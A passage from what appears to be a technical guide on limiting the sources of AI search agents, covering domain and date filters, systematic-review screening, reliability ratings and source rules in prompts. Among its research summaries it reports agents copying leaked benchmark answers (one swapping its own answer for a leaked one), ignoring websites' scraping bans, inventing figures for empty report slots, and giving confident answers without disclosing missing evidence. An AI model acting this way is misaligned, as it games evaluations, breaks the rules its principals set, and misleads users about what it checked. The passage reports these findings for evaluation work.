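Filters can also fail because two tools interpret the same entry differently. Anthropic's page-fetching tool never matches an entry that includes a path, so such an entry allows nothing on an allowlist and blocks nothing on a blocklist.

| List containing only `example.com/blog` | Search tool | Page-fetching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Returns only the blog | Opens nothing |
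| Blocklist | Returns everything except the blog | Opens everything, including the blog |

The allowlist fails safely because the model can find a post on the blog but cannot open it, and the developer will probably notice the problem. The blocklist's failure is hidden because the blog disappears from the search results and the filter appears to work, but the model can still open a post if the user or another page supplies the address.

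A mixed allowlist is harder to diagnose. If a developer lists four whole domains and one path on a fifth site, the model can open pages from the four domains but none from the fifth. Its answers will rely on search results alone for that site, and the developer may blame the model for not reading further.

For the fetching tool, the developer has to list the whole domain, so an allowlist admits more pages than the developer wanted and a blocklist excludes more. If that is unacceptable, the developer needs separate software that checks a page's path before fetching it.

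### Blocked domains in OpenAI's list of sources

Developers sometimes suspect that a filter has failed but cannot tell why. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer described 213 tests of the web search tool with GPT-5.4 mini. Each request included a blocklist and asked for basic information about a company. In 13 tests (6%), a blocked domain appeared in the list of sources OpenAI returned.

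The developer later wrote that the count was sometimes 5, sometimes 13 and sometimes 65, but did not say how many tests each run included. Another participant could not reproduce the fault, and the developer then reported that it had not come back in two or three further runs. The participant did confirm a smaller problem, which was that OpenAI's Python library omitted the blocklist from its description of the tool's settings, although OpenAI's servers accepted it.

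This is weak evidence that OpenAI's filter was unreliable. It comes from one user, who published neither the domains nor the full responses. Another commenter guessed that the service might have compared hostnames incorrectly or filtered only after retrieval. The list may also include pages that the search retrieved but didn't pass to the model, so a blocked page could have appeared there even if the model received none of its text.

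The later clean runs are also hard to interpret. If each covered about 200 cases and the fault still occurred at random 6% of the time, a run with no failures would be extremely unlikely. OpenAI may have fixed something, or the fault may have occurred only during certain periods. The thread is a good reason to test a blocklist before relying on it, but its figures do not give a failure rate for the tool.

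### Benchmark answers found during the test

Researchers who test search agents have better evidence about what blocking a website achieves. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Many of those answers are on the web, where an agent can find and copy them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem and measured it in three of Perplexity's Sonar agents.

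The researchers used Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. For each question, they checked whether the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a copy of the test and submitted that one instead.

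The agents did better on the affected questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but those questions may have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the agents had been using the copies.

The effect on the whole benchmark was small because few questions were affected. If the 15% means percentage points, a drop that size on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total score by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on a test this hard, and mention that OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2%. A half-point drop would not reverse that ranking but could reverse a closer one.

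Blocking Hugging Face also left other places where the answers might be found. With the site blocked, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA remained far above those with no search. Much of that advantage may come from legitimate research, but some may come from answers in papers, blogs and other copies, and the experiment cannot separate the two. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on both tests fell below those with unrestricted search. This suggests that later pages helped, though some of them may have contained useful new information rather than leaked answers. Perplexity's date filter could also let through pages with no date.

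The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had already tried to prevent this by requiring users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded open copies. Some uploaders also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that benchmark authors include so that AI companies can find the data and exclude it from training. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including a search for the exact question in the retrieved text, much like WebGPT's filter for runs of ten words.

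The researchers also tried Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspected that those agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The rates therefore apply only to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025 and may differ widely elsewhere.

An agent can come across a Hugging Face address without seeing the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between finding a page connected with a benchmark, opening a page that contains the question, and opening one that contains both the question and the answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The agent opened a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, but fewer than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

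The agent usually responded correctly after opening the answer, but finding a benchmark page did not by itself improve its accuracy. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, it scored 88.0% when its search had returned a suspicious address and 92.8% when it had not. A filter or audit that checks only addresses could therefore raise many false alarms.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to have compared the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with the score on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). But the agent opened an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add about two points at most. Their detector may have missed a case or two, but some of the gap is probably because the 77 questions differed in difficulty from the rest.

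Their smaller test of commercial agents shows that a high leakage rate can have little effect on the score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers can have added very little.

Restricting an agent to reputable sources may not prevent leaks either. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, opened no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. An allowlist of medical databases would have permitted those articles, so testers have to consider where the questions came from.

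Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a small example of what happens when a filter blocks the leaking pages, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. After the first results were out, an improved detector flagged 11 answers that a team of Claude agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic updated its blocklist and ran those questions again without the leaks. Claude still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

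Such blocklists go out of date as new copies appear, and agents may add to the problem. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's investigation, describes commercial websites that create a permanent public page for every search query. When agents search those sites during a test, they leave fragments of their work in the addresses of new public pages, which a blocklist made before the test could not have included.

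### Publishers that had blocked AI crawlers

Copies also weaken the rules that publishers set for their own work. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers, some of which had used robots.txt to refuse the tools' crawlers. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles per publisher and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of a Google search.

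Perplexity's paid version, Perplexity Pro, correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, although the articles were behind a paywall and the magazine had blocked Perplexity's crawlers. The researchers suggest that Perplexity may have disregarded the magazine's robots.txt, but they acknowledge that it could have found the information in other publications.

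A website's block on a crawler can fail even if the crawler obeys it. For example, USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but Yahoo News had republished one of the newspaper's articles, and ChatGPT cited that copy. To keep the text out of ChatGPT's answers, USA Today would have needed Yahoo to apply the same block, or OpenAI to recognise the copy.

Permission to crawl a publisher's site did not guarantee correct answers either. Ten of the publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler and was covered by its owner's partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts. An allowlist has the same limit, because the tool may not find a source that the list permits.

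The researchers ran each query once, though the tools' answers can vary between attempts. They could see each publisher's robots.txt file, but not whether the publisher used other blocking services. The figures describe products from early 2025, so they are better evidence of how a publisher's block can fail than of how often it fails today.

### Search limited to the past

Date limits are harder to enforce than domain limits because a web page may contain text from many dates. They matter most in retrospective forecasting, also called backtesting, such as the test on semaglutide's sales. Researchers usually rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude anything dated after the cut-off.

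*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of date filters failing. In one, the researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. The examples show that such leaks occur, but not how common they are.

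El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much later information gets through search engines' date filters, using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they set the cut-off at the day the question opened, generated 10 to 20 searches, and collected about 100 pages through Google's date filter. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. An AI model then scored each page from 0, for no relevant later information, to 4, for directly revealing the answer.

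About a third of the pages from each search engine contained some information from after the cut-off. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had at least one that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages count a question if any of its roughly 100 pages leaked, so an agent that opens only five pages would encounter leaks less often. The model that scored the pages matched human labels 76% of the time on 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

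The leaks had several causes. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 that its editors had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose main text had nothing new but whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO's membership, a page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A filter that drops undated pages, as AWS's does, would have missed this page because it had a date, even though the date was wrong.

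A page can reveal the answer by leaving something out. One question from 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. A filter that looks for statements about later events could easily miss such an omission.

Earlier cut-offs produced more leaks, probably because there had been more time for the pages to change. Among Google results, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

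El Lahib and colleagues then tested whether the leaks improved forecasts. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, a period after the model's training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

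| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major leaks and direct answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Direct answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Pages that leaked the answer more than halved the model's error, while clean pages barely helped. This probably overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because the researchers included only questions for which at least one page leaked the answer, and they gave the model the leaking pages by themselves. In practice, a model would have to pick those pages out from dozens of others. The same model also scored the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. Even so, a forecasting system could appear much better than it is because its search filter let leaking pages through.

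Search rankings can also leak later knowledge, even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 outbreak. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only later. Google had filtered the pages by date but ranked them with its current system, which may reflect what people learned afterwards. Paleka and colleagues treat this as a strong hypothesis rather than a confirmed explanation because they had no 2018 ranking for comparison.

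Removing pages that obviously mention later events helps, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it can also distort the test. A page might have contained a mistaken prediction before it was updated. If a filter removes the page, that prediction can't mislead the model as it might have misled a forecaster at the time.

Saved copies of the web solve more of the problem because editors cannot add later information to them. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system from FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, that gives the model only pages saved before the outcome was known. But the system still uses Google's current search to rank those pages, so later knowledge can affect which ones the model reads. Researchers could instead rank the pages with a simple word-matching method or an older language model, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this may make the search much worse. The test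 could then underestimate how well the model would have forecast with a good search engine.

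## Rules that require judging a source

Address and date filters can't apply a rule like "only randomised trials". PubMed can list a randomised trial of semaglutide, an editorial about the trial and a letter disputing the editorial, all at addresses on the same site. Rules such as "primary documents" and "no marketing" have the same problem, so a person or a model has to judge whether each source qualifies.

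Medical researchers have long judged sources by hand in systematic reviews, which aim to find and combine every study on a question. They state their inclusion and exclusion criteria in advance, search several databases, and screen the results by title and abstract, then by full text. Published reviews list the included studies, so researchers can measure how well a language model applies the criteria by comparing its decisions with the reviewers'. Systematic reviews therefore provide better measurements than any other use of such rules.

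### From a criterion to a decision

Whoever writes the rule should first turn it into questions that a reader can answer from the document. For "only randomised trials", these might be:

- Does the document report results from its authors' own study? (This excludes reviews, editorials and plans for future trials.)
- Did the study compare two or more groups of people?
- Did the researchers assign people to the groups by chance?

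The other two rules, on primary sources and marketing, are harder to apply. An FDA label is a primary document for what the agency approved but a secondary one for the trials it summarises, so whether it counts as primary depends on the claim it is cited for. Novo Nordisk's sales pages for semaglutide clearly fail the "no marketing" rule, but the company also paid for trials that appeared in medical journals. A rule against pages that mainly promote a product would allow those trials, while a rule against anything the manufacturer funded would exclude them, along with most of the large trials of the drug.

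Unclear criteria may make screening harder for both people and models. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) had six language models and three researchers repeat the screening for 23 Cochrane Library reviews. The models and researchers tended to struggle with the same reviews, though the link was weak. Sanghera and colleagues suggest that some reviews may have described their criteria less clearly than others.

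The software then collects the metadata and text needed to answer the questions. An abstract usually reveals whether a study was randomised, but the funding statement may appear only in the full text. If the software reads only abstracts, it will often have to guess whether a study meets a rule about funding.

For each question, the model should be able to answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, researchers told GPT-4o to answer "maybe" when an abstract gave too little information to exclude a study, and they kept those studies for the next stage. GPT-4o let through all 13 studies that people finally selected, but also 96 that it should have excluded.

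The model should also record a reason, preferably by quoting the document ("we randomised 1,200 patients"), so that a person can check the decision in seconds. Recording a reason may not make the decision more accurate. When Sanghera and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, sensitivity and accuracy did not improve, and their final set-up limited each answer to five tokens. They used models from 2024, and newer ones may benefit more. Even if accuracy stays the same, a recorded reason is useful because a company that leaves out a source may later have to explain why.

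Doubtful cases should go to a person. In *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discarded papers with clearly unrelated titles, then sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A reviewer checked only the titles of papers at levels two and three, and read the full abstracts at levels four and five. The researchers report that each step kept every relevant paper and removed about 84% of the others. A person should also check a sample of the papers that the model confidently rejected, because a model can be confident and wrong.

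### Why a good screen can pass mostly ineligible sources

Researchers describe a screen's errors with two measures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible sources that the screen passes. Specificity is the share of ineligible sources that it rejects. Neither measure gives precision, which is the share of passed sources that are eligible.

Suppose a search for semaglutide trials returns 10,000 documents, of which 100 are eligible, and the screen has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

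| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ineligible | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The screen passes 590 documents, and only 95 of them are eligible, so its precision is about 16%. It rejects 95% of the ineligible documents, but there are so many of them that the remaining 5% still outnumber the eligible ones by five to one. If *p* is the share of candidates that are eligible, then

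precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Raising sensitivity to 99% would barely change the precision in this example, but raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 49%. A better search would also help, since the original screen would have a precision of 95% if half the candidates were eligible.

Sanghera and colleagues first tested the models on 800 records, about a third of which were eligible, and the best precision was 92.7%. They then used all 119,695 records from the repeated searches, of which roughly one in 440 was eligible. Sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%, but precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%. Testing a "no marketing" classifier on equal numbers of marketing pages and other pages could be similarly misleading about how it will perform on real search results.

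A screen with low precision can still be useful. In *Streamlining systematic reviews with large language models using prompt engineering*, a model reduced 14,439 records to 3,280 and kept all 20 eligible ones. More than 99% of the records it passed were ineligible, but the reviewers had over 11,000 fewer records to read.

### Language models compared with human screeners

Some of the best published results come from otto-SR, a system that automates systematic reviews. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews and compared it with researchers who had graduate-level training. They used the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full texts as the correct answers.

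| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Human researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |

If 1% of the candidates were eligible, these figures would give both a precision of about 30%, but the people would miss 18 of every 100 eligible studies and otto-SR would miss about three.

Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and two people checked every discrepancy. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original reviews, but if the reviewers overlooked others, their lists are incomplete, and most tests that score a model against such lists would count finding a missed study as an error. The developers reported these results themselves in a preprint. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses GPT-4.1 and had not been publicly released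 as of 2026, so others cannot easily check the results.

A model may also have seen a published review, including its list of studies, during training. Sanghera and colleagues used reviews from August 2023, which were online before some of their models' training data ended. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* avoided this by using four reviews published after its models' training data ended. Across 515 prompts, the Llama and Mistral models averaged 83.6% sensitivity and 36.6% specificity. But these were weaker models, and many of the prompts deliberately left out useful information, so the low scores don't show how much leaked answers raised scores in earlier tests. Adding the review's selection criteria to the prompt was one of the most helpful changes.

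The rules most similar to "only randomised trials" are those about how a study was designed. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covered five reviews. Some were of economic evaluations or of studies that imitate a trial using existing data. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review. Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%, but generally left fewer records for people to read.

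Newer models show similar differences. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro when high sensitivity is crucial and GPT-5 when excluding ineligible records matters more.

Systematic reviewers usually put sensitivity first, because nobody will look again at an eligible study that the abstract screen rejected, while someone reading the full text will probably catch an ineligible study that passed. Sanghera and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with varying degrees of bias towards inclusion. Using the prompt with the second-strongest bias, GPT-3.5 found every eligible record in the set of 800.

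A research agent that has to obey a "no marketing" rule may instead need to put keeping bad sources out ahead of finding every good one. It often has no later stage to catch mistakes, so a marketing page that passes the screen can go straight into the answer. Missing one of several good sources usually does less harm. A second screen based on the full text would help. With the same 95% sensitivity and specificity, and errors unrelated to the first screen's, it would reduce the 590 documents in the example to about 115 and raise precision to 78%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a model that misjudges a page once may misjudge it again.

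### Why search engines return what people exclude

A screen can be applied only to sources that the search finds, and writing an exclusion into the search query can make the search worse. *CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a quiet hotel away from noisy nightlife. A search engine may rank a review that complains about noisy nightlife above one that praises soundproofing and quiet back rooms, because the complaint repeats the words in the query, even though the second review describes a more suitable hotel.

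In vector search, words such as "without" or "except" often change the query's vector very little, but naming the thing to exclude moves the vector closer to pages about it. A search for "semaglutide evidence, no marketing" may therefore return more pages about marketing than a search for "semaglutide evidence".

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is an early test of a related problem, negation in the documents themselves. It uses 2,556 pairs of passages that are nearly identical apart from a negation. In one passage, for example, stainless steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", and in the other passage of the pair it replaced nickel in those countries too. Each passage has its own query, and a model scores a point only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would score 25%. The models that compare vectors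 all scored below 12%, because they usually ranked the same passage first for both queries. The best model, which processed the query and passage together, scored 50.6%.

In *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested queries that exclude something, such as a request for science-fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. For each of 3,452 queries, they checked whether the model ranked the wanted document above the excluded one. Most models did so less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

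Models that read the query and document together have improved considerably. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 70.1% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o3-mini on the 2023 NevIR test, but only 22.6% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces vectors for search. Training a model on either NevIR or ExcluIR rarely improved its results on the other, so a model that understands "not" in a document may still mishandle "except" in a query.

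The newest tests show the same weakness in vector search. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran the ExcluIR queries with four embedding models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series. The wanted document appeared in the top five results for about 94% of the queries, but the excluded one also appeared there for 73% to 89%. These queries exclude something closely related to the wanted document, so ordinary exclusions may fail less often.

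Simple word matching doesn't solve the problem either. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues edited documents that supported a claim so that they supported the opposite (*Coverage Under Contradiction*, 2026). When the edits were tiny, BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, scored the original higher 84% of the time, while two vector models did so 58% and 56% of the time. But BM25 was responding to the change in wording. On ExcluIR, where the query names the thing to exclude, BM25 ranked the wanted document first only 53% of the time.

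One remedy is to score the excluded part of the query separately. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to extract it, so that "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport" yielded "Dayton International Airport". They then calculated

new score = similarity to the whole query − *β* × similarity to the excluded part,

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. With *β* at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39% to 54% of queries, and the wanted one still appeared about 93% to 94% of the time. With *β* at 1, the excluded document almost disappeared, but the models also lost many of the wanted ones. The penalty can hit a page that mentions the excluded thing only in passing, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor among the cast.

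Another remedy is to have a language model reread the top results. In *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a combination of three search methods ranked both queries correctly for 10.8% of NevIR pairs. When Qwen3-14B graded and reordered the top 20 results, the figure rose to 59.0%. Improving the order within each pair wasn't enough. A ranker trained only on the pairs chose the right passage slightly more often than the original search, but moved it from an average of 4th place to 92nd, where an agent would probably never open it.

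The simplest way to apply a source rule is usually to search for the topic alone and then apply the exclusion to the results. Kim and colleagues found that removing the exclusion from the query greatly reduced unwanted results but also lost some wanted ones, so the agent may need to collect more results before it screens them. If the excluded source is a whole website, an address filter is more reliable than either putting the exclusion in the query or screening the results afterward.

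### Reliability ratings

Judging every source takes time, so a developer may prefer to use published ratings. NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, scores each from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether it corrects errors and discloses who owns it. A rule could admit only news sites above a certain score. Wikipedia's editors maintain a public list of frequently discussed sources and summarise how reliable they consider each one.

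Ratings are quick to apply and work the same way for every question. Their publishers set them before anyone asks the question, so a model can't lower a source's rating because of the answer it gives. But most ratings cover whole outlets, and a reliable newspaper may also publish opinion columns and sponsored articles. Wikipedia's editors partly address this by rating some outlets differently by subject. For example, they rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science as less reliable than its other news. Many specialist sites have no rating, so the developer still needs a default for them.

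A more serious objection is that a rule based on ratings carries over the raters' biases. A criterion that rewards a formal corrections policy may favour large organisations over a careful blogger, and raters who know one country's press well may misjudge another's. Political bias is the most contentious case. US Republicans have accused NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets, which the company denies. If the accusation were true, a developer who used the ratings would spread the bias to its system's answers, and users might never learn why certain outlets were missing.

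Having a language model judge each source individually doesn't avoid bias, because the model has its own tendencies from training, which are harder to inspect than a published list of criteria and scores. The developer can test for a rater's influence by applying the rule with ratings from two independent organisations and looking at the sources they disagree on. If those sources lean mostly one way politically, or come mostly from one country, a person should review them before the rule goes into use.

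Ratings are most useful for excluding outlets that independent raters agree are very poor. They can't replace judgement for the rules in this section, because a high score doesn't make a newspaper article a randomised trial or a company's press release an independent account.

For research papers, it is often better to apply a published checklist to each study. Systematic reviewers use checklists to assess the risk of bias, asking, for instance, whether the researchers concealed the order in which they would assign patients to treatments. Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR on this task, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. otto-SR scored 0.98 using a checklist for randomised trials and 0.95 using one for observational studies, but only 0.74 using one for studies of diagnostic tests. A checklist also reflects its authors' opinions, but they are opinions about how to run a study,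 and a reader can check each answer against the paper.

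## Rules given to the model as instructions

The quickest way for a developer to set a rule such as "no marketing" is to write it into the prompt and have the model apply it while it searches, reads and writes, with no separate screening step. Unlike a list of domains, an instruction can include the rule's purpose and exceptions, but it works only if the model follows it.

### When the prompt is the only option

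Many people rely on instructions because the product gives them no other way to control its sources. SlashGear's *How To Force AI Tools To Use High-Quality Sources*, a consumer guide, noted that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini had a dedicated setting for choosing sources at the time. It suggested a prompt that names acceptable technology publications, rules out forums and social media, and tells the chatbot to report when good sources are lacking. In the writer's experience, both chatbots mostly complied but sometimes cited Reddit, especially as the conversation grew longer, though the guide did not measure how often this happened.

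A developer had the same problem with the December 2025 version of Google's Deep Research agent and wanted it to search only uploaded files. In *Restrict Deep Research to provided files*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the developer asked whether a setting could turn off web search or whether an instruction in the prompt was the only way. The reply called the request reasonable and said it was on the roadmap for the next version, which implied that no such setting existed yet.

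That changed in April 2026, when Google announced in *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) that developers using the new version could turn off web access entirely and search only their own data. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the agent can search the web, read pages and run code by default, but a developer can restrict it by supplying a list of tools. A separate guide, *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, explains that listing only file search and connections to private databases limits the agent to private sources.

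One of Google's examples makes this less certain. The agent's task is to compare a company's annual report with "current public web news", which requires web access, but the request lists file search as the only tool. Either the example is wrong or listing file search alone doesn't turn the web off. A developer with confidential files should test this first, for instance by asking the agent for a fact that appears only in today's news.

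The tool list also turns web search on or off as a whole. A developer who wants the agent to search only the five health domains from the semaglutide example still has to put that restriction in the prompt.

### How often models follow a source instruction

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) includes one of the few direct tests of a source list in a prompt. The service it studied answered questions from web search, and the outlets it cited most included the Icelandic news sites Vísir and mbl.is. Adding a list of trusted domains to the prompt raised the share of citations that went to those domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), so most citations still went elsewhere.

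Some of those citations may have been unavoidable, because the listed sites may not have answered every question. But the outlet that experts had flagged most often received ten citations both with and without the list. The live service used the same model, the same questions and a nearly identical prompt, yet cited a noticeably different mix of outlets. The main differences were the format in which the model reported its sources and a gap of a few days, so the output format may have affected the citations more than the list did.

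*ScrapeBench* (2026) tested a related rule, a website's own ban on scraping (collecting its content automatically). It ran six AI agents on 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping and varied what the prompt said about the ban.

| What the prompt contained | Share of sites where the agent complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of the ban | Near zero for five agents, 11% for Grok |
| An explicit instruction to comply | Claude 40.1% |
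| Links to the site's terms and robots.txt | Claude 41.5% |
| The full text of both | Above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini, 2.9% for Qwen |
| An instruction to ignore both | Claude 99.7%, Gemini 41.6%, GPT 11.7%, Kimi 9.5%, Qwen 1.7%, Grok 0.6% |

Claude complied far more often when the prompt contained the text of the ban than when it contained only links. Agents may not open the documents that contain the rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on software projects that publish policies on AI-written code. The agents opened the relevant policy file on their own in only 12 of 347 runs. A developer who keeps a source policy in a separate document should therefore paste it into the prompt.

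These rates vary too much between models and wordings to predict how well a different rule will work. A team can test its own rule without special software. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), researchers gave seven research agents the same prompt five times each, then checked by hand whether every reference existed and was open-access.

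### Five ways an instruction can fail

Suppose a prompt about semaglutide says "use only health agencies and peer-reviewed research", and the answer repeats a claim from a pharmacy's blog. At least five failures could produce this answer, and they need different remedies. The developer can usually tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the task several times.

| Failure | What the developer would observe |
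|---|---|
| The model misread the rule | Asked separately whether the rule permits the blog, the model says yes |
| The rule got lost | Violations appear late in the task or in one subagent's work, and repeating the rule there stops them |
| Another instruction took priority | Violations stop when the developer removes the other instruction |
| The permitted sources had no answer | Violations stop when the developer adds a permitted document that has the answer |
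| The model disregarded the rule | The model interprets the rule correctly and has a permitted answer available, but still uses the blog, especially when this improves its result |

A model is most likely to misread a rule that leaves a category open. SlashGear's prompt allows a list of named publications "and similar outlets", so the model must decide what counts as similar. Under the semaglutide rule, a model might accept the pharmacy's blog because the post summarises a peer-reviewed trial. The developer can fix this by adding a sentence such as "cite the trial itself, not a page about it".

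An agent can lose track of a rule during a long task because search results and notes pile up after the original instruction. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this goal drifting. The agent follows details in what it has read, and its report departs from the user's constraints. The rule can also disappear when a system truncates its context, or when a lead agent leaves the rule out of its subagents' prompts. The developer can read those prompts to check whether the rule is there.

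Asking the model to repeat the rule at the end is a weaker test than it seems, because a model can recall a rule it has broken. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports this in brainstorming over several turns of conversation. A model that can recite a rule still has the text, but may have given it little weight while working. The developer could instead repeat the rule halfway through some runs and see whether those have fewer violations. People should check at least a sample of the results, because an AI judge can miss violations. On 486 items labelled by both humans and an AI judge, the humans found constraints unmet in 12.6% of cases and the AI judge in only 5.3%.

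Conflicts between instructions aren't always obvious. A prompt that asks for "at least 30 sources" but limits the agent to five websites may be impossible to satisfy, so the model has to choose which part to break. In *ScrapeBench*, the conflict was deliberate, and most agents ignored the website's ban when the user told them to. Claude, however, complied with the ban more often when told to ignore it than when explicitly asked to comply. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a test of 11 agents on commercial tasks, offers a possible reason. It suggests that mentioning copyright may make some models more careful, even when the user mentions it only to dismiss it. Claude may also have recognised an open request to break the rules and refused.

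When the permitted sources have no answer, the model may use other sources or its own knowledge. Yu and colleagues associate this with reports that have a fixed structure, where the model fills an empty slot with knowledge from its training instead of leaving it blank. For example, it may put a number in a table row for "sales in 2025" when no permitted source gives one. Google recommends telling its agent to state that a figure is a projection or unavailable, and not to estimate it.

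An agent can also mislead people while using only permitted sources, if it doesn't say that its evidence is incomplete. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) describes systems that retrieve well from the documents they are allowed to see and cite them honestly, but don't mention that important evidence is missing from those documents. A manager who asks whether a supplier has any legal disputes might get a well-cited "none found" from an agent that has no access to the legal department's files. The fallback instruction should therefore tell the agent to name what it could not check.

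### When the model knows the rule and breaks it

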